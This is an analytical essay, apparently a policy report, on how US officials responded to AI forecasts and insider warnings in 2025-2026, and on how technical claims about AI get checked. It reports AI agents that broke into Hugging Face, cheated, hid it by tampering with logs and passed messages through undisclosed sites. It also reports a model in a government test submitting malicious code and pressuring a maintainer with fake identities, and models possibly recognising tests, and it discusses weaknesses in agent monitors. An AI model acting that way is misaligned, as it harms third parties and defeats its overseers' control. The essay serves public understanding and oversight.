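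### From test scores to catastrophe

Test scores are an imperfect guide even to the abilities they are meant to measure. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog cites a METR finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass a popular test. By the maintainers' standards, one model's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about eight.

Accuracy in predicting test scores has so far been almost no help in judging who is right on the larger questions. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later predicted the scores about equally well. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the risk of extinction. Those questions ranged from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, so people who understand AI better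 may still worry about it more, or less. But nobody can cite the tournament as evidence that accurate forecasters share their view of the danger.

Results on dangerous abilities are more relevant. Respondents to the AI Digest survey thought it unlikely that models would give meaningful help to novices trying to make biological or chemical weapons, but OpenAI later judged otherwise. The respondents also underestimated AI's skill at hacking. These errors favour people who expected dangerous abilities early, but the argument for expecting catastrophe also requires AI systems to pursue aims their developers did not intend and to succeed despite human opposition.

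The graded part of *AI 2027* made few predictions about how AI would behave, and one of them may have been too optimistic. It predicted no further public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots insulted and threatened users. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler", partly at users' prompting. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the aims its developers intend. They give no probability, so the claim will be hard to score even if such a system arrives in 2027.

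## Have officials listened less after misses and more after hits?

In the second week of September 2026, dozens of members of Congress called for new laws on AI, prompted by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher with no well-known forecasts. AI forecasters' records gave little reason to reassess them at the time. The AI Futures Project's latest estimate put progress at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, not much better than in July, and the project did not find until November that even its fastest model had been too slow.

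Officials may have been responding to forecasters' records, to incidents that anyone could see, or to their own party and interests. The evidence is indirect because it covers only what officials said and did in public. It includes no surveys or interviews that measured how much legislators or their staff trust particular forecasters.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | David Sacks, a White House adviser, declares that "Doomer narratives were wrong" |
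| November 2025 | Sacks attacks the funding and motives behind the warnings |
| April to June 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos model alarms the White House, and President Trump orders a voluntary scheme for examining new models |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 8 September 2026 | Coxon resigns, and his colleague Evan Hubinger puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% |
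| 9 to 14 September 2026 | Lawmakers of both parties call for rules, and Trump calls the warnings a hoax |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six AI companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 30 September 2026 | A Senate subcommittee holds its hearing on rogue agents |
| October 2026 | The New York City Council questions former AI researchers and company executives |
| November 2026 | The British prime minister and *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, issue warnings of their own |

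### Sacks and the failed forecasts

In an August 2025 post, Sacks appealed to the forecasters' record, saying they had expected one company's AI to improve itself and leave every rival behind, whereas five American companies were competing closely. He was right about the competition. But he also wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and that predictions of apocalyptic job losses were as overhyped as AGI, as Lichtenberg reports in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (2025). Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes his caveat that the race was highly dynamic, "so this could change".

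By July 2026 this had changed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on tests that people had set, but they adopted aims that nobody had given them. According to Liu, METR's Chris Painter told senators that the agents found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. An official tracking predictions should have counted this against Sacks, just as Sacks had counted misses against the forecasters. There is little sign that the White House did. Sacks had left his post as AI adviser in May, but according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers in September, when he said that concern about AI was "becoming a panic".

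Sacks distrusted the warnings even before he had a miss to cite. On a podcast in May 2025, three months before his post, he said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, habitually turned legitimate concerns into sensational headlines, and that people should worry about the agenda behind them. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which admires Sacks, traces the same charge through October 2025, when he accused the company of a strategy of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to protect established companies from competition.

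In November 2025 Sacks widened the attack to what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimates that a few donors have put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. Roytburg reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) that Sacks thought this money had turned Americans against AI, and cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans expected more benefit than harm from AI, though a gap between two such different countries could have many causes. The largest donor, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), replied that it supported nonpartisan work on both the benefits and the risks.

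The funding is a fair reason to look harder at the groups' claims, but it has no bearing on whether their forecasts failed. Sacks questioned Anthropic's motives before the supposed failure, so it cannot have caused his distrust, although it gave him a better argument.

### A warning from someone without a record

Coxon wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reported that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and drew in lawmakers who rarely join debates about governing AI. The Republicans who called for new rules included Senator Ted Cruz, who had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI.

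Cruz called the thread highly concerning and said it reminded him of asking Elon Musk, a year earlier, how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Musk had answered 10 to 20%, according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Musk had also predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. That was a clear miss, but it does not seem to have made Cruz discount Musk's estimate of the risk.

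After Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had all called for slower development, other officials pointed to the speakers' positions in the industry. Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego said "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping", and that Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania urged the president and Congress to heed the industry's own leaders.

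The claims were old. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, traces them through Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Stephen Hawking's warnings and several international summits. Ball thinks people believed Coxon because they assumed those who build a technology understand it best, and complains that journalists hardly asked what the claims were based on. In Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, policy adviser Sam Silverman offered a simpler explanation, that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. That is hard to reconcile with the Senate's AI forums in 2023, which more than 60 senators attended, or its 2024 hearing for AI insiders. But it may be true of many individual members, who would then have had no earlier forecasts to compare with the new warning.

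Much of Coxon's thread was about what people at AI companies believe, which an outside forecaster could not have reported. According to the translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he denied that the warnings were marketing and said that many executives and senior researchers chose careful words for the press but admitted their fears in private. Because these claims were about the present, colleagues could confirm or deny them at once.

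Hubinger wrote 83 minutes later that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling much smarter systems, as Stanciuc reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that concern tends to increase with seniority. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Hubinger's support with making Congress pay attention when it had ignored earlier insiders. "Ignored" is too strong, because committees had invited those insiders to testify.

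Such confirmation is good evidence that some senior staff are afraid, but weaker evidence that their fear is justified. Colleagues at one company see the same research and discuss it, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among independent experts. Staff who thought the danger was small also had less reason to post about it.

The warnings went against the speakers' interests, which usually makes a claim more informative. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, and Hubinger criticised his own employer in public. But a personal sacrifice can't have been enough by itself, because Kokotajlo had also risked about $2 million when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, and the response in Congress was much smaller.

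The best argument against Coxon is that he brought no new evidence of danger. *Follow the Power*, a newsletter by amuse that is hostile to him, reports that when *WIRED* asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said "No, not yet". It argues that the press treated a forecast as a disclosure. This is a reasonable criticism of how people used his claims about extinction, but it overlooks what he disclosed about his colleagues' beliefs. The newsletter also notes that Kokotajlo and two other safety advocates shared the thread within 15 minutes, and that *The Wall Street Journal* had a story ready before Coxon posted. These facts help explain how the warning spread, but they don't make it less likely to be true.

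### What the incidents changed

The White House had already shown in the spring that it would respond to a danger it could observe. The preview of Mythos, which was unexpectedly good at hacking, set off days of round-the-clock alarm among senior officials, according to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026). In June, less than a year after his administration's adviser had declared the doomers wrong, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that let the government examine advanced models before their release.

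Congress responded more slowly to the July break-in. The evidence from three periods suggests that neither an incident nor an insider's warning is always enough to produce a broad reaction.

| Period | Warnings from insiders | Incidents | Response in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton, Kokotajlo and others leave AI companies and speak out | None on the scale of the Hugging Face attack | Forums and hearings, but no law |
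| July and August 2026 | More than 1,000 AI company employees sign a call to slow down | The Hugging Face attack | Letters to OpenAI and a few bills |
| September 2026 | Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, then the heads of three companies | Reports of more sites used by OpenAI's agents | Dozens of lawmakers call for rules |

The comparison can't show which factor mattered most, because too much happened in the same week. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, and six research groups reported that its agents had passed messages through at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed, according to The Next Web. The midterm elections were two months away. Still, July had both a serious incident and a warning from over a thousand insiders, and the reaction stayed fairly narrow. A named person who had just resigned, backed by a colleague who gave a frightening number, seems to have reached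 politicians in a way that an open letter did not.

Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". Yet the alarm over AI produced more attention than legislation. According to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill by mid-September, but the House had only a few legislative days left before the election, and none of the House proposals was close to passing.

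Officials could reasonably trust a forecaster more after an incident that the forecaster had expected and others had not. *AI 2027* predicted that AI trained to code would become good at hacking, so its authors had some claim to this extra trust. Coxon, who benefited most from the change in mood, had made no such forecast. This suggests that the incidents made warnings in general more credible, including those from people who had predicted nothing.

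The Senate hearing of 30 September also focused on the Hugging Face attack. Altman, whose company knew most about the attack, declined to attend. Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage that their agents cause, and Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents never become public. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that several lawmakers backed Painter's request for more public reporting. He mentions no question about whether the witnesses' earlier forecasts had come true, though Kokotajlo, who had the longest forecasting record among them, was there.

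In New York, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, did press the companies for numbers. Dugan of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's head of policy development, Morgan Dwyer, said she didn't know the probability of a catastrophe and didn't think it mattered whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. The difference matters a great deal to a city deciding how much to restrict a useful technology, even if her answer sounds responsible.

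### Party, China and the accord

Democrats led the calls for rules in September, and a smaller number of Republicans joined. Trump repeatedly rejected the warnings. When asked on 10 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any", as Mason reports in *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). Four days later he called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and the calls for limits a "sick conspiracy", according to The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026).

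On 21 September Trump also appealed to failed forecasts, writing that the people who now warned that AI would kill everyone were the same ones who had said global warming would do so within twelve years. The post, reproduced in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), did not name anyone who had made both predictions. A forecaster's reputation should depend on their own conduct, but Trump was blaming AI researchers for errors he attributed to climate campaigners.

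Party explains much of how officials responded, but there were many exceptions. Among Republicans, Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI and Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked for a special session on AI, while House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that emergency regulation would lose the race to China. Democrats disagreed as well. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI, while others preferred safety reviews or mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. At the Senate hearing, the Democrat Gary Peters and the Republican Joni Ernst both feared falling behind China. Gallego replied that China's government tightly controls the internet and was unlikely to let rogue agents operate freely.

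Both sides had something to gain. Sacks said the election gave politicians a reason to amplify fear, and Democrats did see Trump's position as a weakness they could use. The administration was counting on AI for economic growth. When Trump wanted agreement that people were too worried, he called Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips that most advanced AI depends on. Huang may well believe what he said, but his reassurance also helped Nvidia's business, while a warning from Coxon was bad for Anthropic's.

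The backlash against the forecasters also followed their success in getting attention, not a failed prediction. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including that AI safety is a "doomer cult" or a project of the left. Each became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups the industry funds, although some had no known ties. Johnston looked for accounts that promoted these attacks, so the study shows who was loudest but not what sceptics in general thought.

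Trump's actions were less dismissive than his words. On 29 September he and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page accord. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have internal teams check these controls, bring in independent auditors, and have a committee of each company's board oversee the results. Five days later Trump announced a task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

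The accord is not legally binding. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing", and compares it with the voluntary promises that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. Blumenthal objected that companies that were only "morally bound" could simply stop being bound. According to the law firm's summary, the accord does not limit the automation of AI research, which was Kokotajlo's main worry. The White House therefore acted on the idea that AI models can misbehave, which it had seen for itself, and gave almost no weight to the forecast of what automated research would lead to.

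American party politics can't account for concern in other countries. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that European Union officials called for global rules the week Coxon resigned. The British prime minister and *Qiushi* followed with warnings in November. However, these governments had seen the same incidents as everyone else, and by November the forecasters' record had also improved, so the later warnings do little to show whether officials were responding to the incidents or to the forecasters' record.

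### Whether the warnings failed and fed the race

Some critics think forecasters receive more credibility than they have earned, and have done harm with it. In March 2026, Marcus argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI had sped it up by insisting that AGI was near. He said their claims had given AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that the technology was vital to national survival. He feared that nobody would listen when real AGI arrived. He also quoted Casey Mock, who wrote that the community's predictions had been "nearly without exception, wrong", largely because it expected politicians to respond sensibly to careful arguments.

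Marcus's main example is the Pentagon. When Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human control, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to OpenAI. Marcus thinks Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because forecasters had told Washington that AI would change the world. The military might have wanted the tools anyway, since they were already useful.

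Mock's verdict on accuracy is much too sweeping. Progress in 2025 was roughly two-thirds as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, and in several tests forecasters predicted too little progress. The claims that failed most clearly came from company leaders such as Musk and Altman. Marcus's own record has a similar problem. In the summer of 2025, he saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists and technologists except in menial work such as autocomplete for coding. A year later, Ajeya Cotra judged that AI had arguably produced research worthy of a top journal.

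The AI Futures Project's defence, that *AI 2027* described an unusually fast case, addresses the charge that its forecasts had already failed but not the charge that they intensified the AI race, because an accurate forecast of powerful AI could intensify the race even more.

Trump's words support Marcus and Mock on this point. In the post that mocked the warnings, he also wrote that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" He agreed with the forecasters about how powerful AI would become but disagreed about the danger. Forecasters usually present the two claims together, but an official who accepts only the claim about power has a strong reason to go faster. Mythos may have had a similar effect. In *AI #165*, published in April, thezvi thought the model was one reason the White House and Anthropic were getting on better, with Trump now saying that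 the company's people were very clever and that he could work with them.

### Whether company warnings are marketing

Critics of Anthropic suspect that it issues warnings either to advertise its products or to win rules that favour large companies. In July 2026 a security expert called the company's warnings about its own AI pure hype (Crilly 2026, *Security expert*). Vice President JD Vance raised the second suspicion in September, saying he felt "a little bit weird" about companies that ask for regulation and calling their requests a potential "Trojan horse".

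Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry, and in 2017 he said publicly that he feared an arms race between AI developers. Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and is not neutral in this dispute, but readers can easily check the dates.

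This is convincing evidence that Amodei is sincere, but not that Anthropic's policy advice is free of self-interest, because someone who honestly fears AI may also prefer rules that suit their own company. In August 2026, Sacks objected more specifically that a body testing every model before release would become a "DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices known for long queues. He predicted delays, a Chinese victory and regulatory capture. An official could accept all these predictions about the rule's effects and still believe that the danger is real.

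The warnings have also had downsides. AI-related shares fell on 14 September after the companies' leaders called for slower development, though the fall is weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI in particular, since a slowdown would also hurt chipmakers and data-centre builders. The US government had earlier put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and lifted them after the company added safeguards. If Anthropic meant its warnings only as advertising, it took a considerable risk that officials would believe them and restrict its models.

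A company's private requests and political spending are better evidence of its motives than how frightening it sounds. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules built around requirements that it said it already met. At the same time, a political fund financed by its president was spending money to oppose state regulation. An official could believe everything OpenAI said about the danger and still notice that the rules it wanted would have changed very little at the company.

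## How do officials check technical claims about AI?

Officials who distrust a speaker's motives can try to check the claim itself. In November 2026, Anthropic published mathematical proofs that anyone could download. But in another case that month, outside assessors published a conclusion after the company had removed most of the evidence for it.

### Proofs that anyone could download

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods based on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers designed these methods to withstand future quantum computers, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has based two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on them. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems faster than earlier methods. According to The Block's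 *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the algorithm is faster only at key sizes far beyond those in use.

The easiest thing to check was whether the theorems were true. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), the proofs came in a form that the program Lean can check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to trust Anthropic or its model about the steps. Somebody still has to read the theorem and check that it means what people think it means.

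A true theorem may also matter very little to a bank. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When* that a verified proof does not necessarily have the security implications people attribute to it. Suppose, with made-up formulas, that the old attack on a key of size n takes 2^(n/4) steps and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 1,024, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^1,000, so the new one is far slower. The new attack becomes faster only for keys larger than about 9,000.

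Human experts had to work out how much computation the new attack would need at real key sizes. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, estimated that breaking today's standards this way would take at least roughly 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number 302 digits long, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that older attacks need far less computing power and are still impractical.

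The panel also expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether they would ever improve it enough to threaten the standards. Answering that question requires a forecast, which a proof checker cannot verify. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice that both standards use.

The panel published its assessment on the same day as the papers, and NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the standards on 3 December, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. The checking took longer than these dates suggest. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that Anthropic had privately shared the findings on 16 November with several cryptographers, some of whom were on the panel. The US government had also seen drafts.

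Anthropic had followed a similar procedure in July, when it announced an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack. HAWK's designers withdrew the method 17 hours after the announcement, but they had known about the attack since June, according to qtonicquantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*. Their withdrawal is about the strongest confirmation possible, because nobody had more reason to find a mistake in the attack.

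A disadvantage of private checking is that news of it leaks. By 29 November, when an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the panel's website without explanation, people were speculating that AI had broken the encryption that protects banks. Two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing hours before the papers appeared. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure the public.

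Neither the panel nor NIST was entirely disinterested. Anthropic had given the panel early copies of the papers, and NIST was judging its own standards. This matters less than it usually would because the papers are public, so a cryptographer who thinks the panel was too relaxed can redo the estimate. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, on a more basic difficulty. He says such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist yet. Experts can therefore check the estimate on paper but can't test it by running the attack.

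Another warning that week came without proof. On 2 December three US agencies said that recent discoveries by AI companies had implications for encryption now in use, though they saw no immediate or widespread threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency said that these discoveries were unpublished and separate from the lattice papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). People outside government therefore have to rely on the agencies' judgment of how serious the discoveries are.

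### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who conducted around 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

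The main measurement was an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. After October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

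Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models. The test scores alone are therefore compatible with hardly any acceleration, and METR's confidence in a doubling depends partly on its other evidence.

Some of that evidence was weak. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason. In its own 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, as Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes. Even accurate answers would not show how fast the company was progressing, because a researcher who writes an experiment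 in an hour may still wait days for the computing power to run it.

The claim that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration was a guess, and METR said so. If progress doubled from one unit a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit. METR's range ran from 1.3 times as fast to three times as fast, so the same 80% could mean 0.24 units or 1.6, nearly seven times as much. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

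### What Anthropic removed, and what remained

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact anything in the report that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Partway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

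Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a serious argument, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the problem METR was studying. But a company could give the same reason for removing something merely embarrassing, and readers can't tell whether any particular redaction was made to avoid embarrassment.

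Outsiders can plot the scores of released models, but thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that those scores could fit either a lasting acceleration or a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. Adding recent unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely. When Anthropic releases a model that METR counted, anyone will be able to test it and see whether its score was about right.

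Outsiders can also draw conclusions from the company's published figures. Anthropic had said that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa used this figure to argue that, under standard economic assumptions, AI coding tools alone were making individual researchers more than twice as productive. The result depends on those assumptions, but readers can examine each of them.

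The study's most useful result for officials may be a discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described the boost that AI gave the company's research as significant but short of a doubling, according to Brinsa. The private version put the central estimate just below a doubling and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

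Both versions of Anthropic's sentence were arguably true, so a fact-checker with only the public version would have found nothing wrong. The difference mattered because a doubling was close to the level at which the company had promised to take further steps. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

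### From trusting the claim to trusting the checker

| | Lattice cryptography | Pace of progress at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the public can see | Four papers with machine-checked proofs | Trends in test scores and a summary of other evidence |
| What a doubter can do | Rerun the proof checker and redo the cost estimate | Compare public scores, then decide whether to trust METR |
| What remains a forecast | Whether researchers can improve the attack enough to matter | Whether progress will go on speeding up |

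Readers who distrust both Anthropic and the panel can still find out whether the lattice theorems are true, but those who distrust METR have very little else to go on when judging its claims. METR itself wrote that the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", so its reputation replaces much of the evidence that readers would normally use. As in Morris's model, officials should give a warning more weight the surer they are that its source is unbiased, so two senators who read the same METR summary could reasonably reach different conclusions.

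There are reasons to trust METR here. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the finding did not simply match their hopes or fears. The team also disclosed that its members disagreed. METR had already shown that it was not just trying to please Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey.

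METR could still have made an honest mistake. METR said its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so another month of work might have changed it again. A second team with the same access could have checked METR's reasoning without Anthropic having to publish anything.

### Government testing

A government laboratory with access to a model can test the model's behavior itself. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

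Officials would have found it hard to believe a forecaster who had only predicted this behaviour. After the test they had records of it, and the institute could run the scenario again. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that telling the model its target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the conduct a severe form of dishonesty. Its agreement is good evidence because the company had strong reason to dispute the finding if it could.

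Safe behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than dangerous behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or better at recognising tests. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but if nothing happens, the testers may only have used the wrong prompt.

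The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, does similar work. It can test models with openly available weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) without the developer's permission, as it did in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It needs the developer's cooperation to test unreleased models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, because testing before release is voluntary in the US. A company that agrees to testing also has some control over which version the government sees and for how long.

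In June 2026 the US government ordered classified benchmarks, which are standard tests with secret contents. Secrecy prevents companies from training a model on the answers, and it lets testers ask about weapons without publishing instructions. But outside scientists can't examine a secret test for badly worded questions or a misleading pass mark. The public has to trust the government, as it has to trust METR in the Anthropic study. An administration that wants to encourage or restrict AI also has reason to prefer one result.

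### Accredited auditors

An auditor usually compares what a company does with a written standard. California passed a law in 2026 that provides for accredited auditors of AI companies, and the House bill that followed the July attack would have the Commerce Department accredit such auditors. An audit can establish whether a company ran the safety tests it promised, who saw the results, and whether anyone overruled them. The quality of those tests depends on whoever wrote the standard.

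A regulator can revoke an auditor's accreditation, which gives the auditor something to lose besides the client's business. That may not be enough if the client chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran an experiment there, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements.

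Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The effect may not be as large for AI, because judging the safety of a model is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, but the reason for it probably still applies. In the voluntary White House accord of September, companies bring in their own auditors, which is closer to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

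### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who have access similar to an employee's inside an AI company. They can notice things that nobody outside would have known to ask about. On 15 October Anthropic announced such access for six METR staff and compared them with the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. In November OpenAI announced similar access for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

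The terms of such arrangements differ a good deal, even between reviews of the same company a few weeks apart.

| Arrangement | What the assessors could see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's report on misaligned models, October 2026 | The company's internal report only | Could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| METR's study of the pace of progress, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Could redact anything not public, but METR could say so |
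| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Similar to an employee | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
| Assessors embedded at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

A company's veto over publishing a review affects what readers can learn, even if the company never uses it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking their review. There is no reason to doubt them. But suppose that half of all reviews are critical and that companies block half of the critical ones. Two-thirds of the published reviews will then be favourable, and a reader who doesn't know about the blocked ones will think the industry is safer than it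 is.

Assessors' terms of access have improved since METR began this kind of work. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the assessors worked from drafts of Anthropic's report and other material the company supplied. METR acknowledged then that its practices would not withstand a developer that set out to game the review. An assessor who works on site for months is harder to mislead than one who relies on documents the company supplies, but Anthropic could still decline individual requests during the November study.

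Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is too generous in one respect, because AI companies invited their evaluators and can stop inviting them. A bank can't choose its examiner or end the examination, and it breaks the law if it withholds records. A separate exercise at OpenAI shows why this difference matters. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the systems it was using, but METR has not verified the repairs, according to Bot Mutiny.

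### Witnesses and international reports

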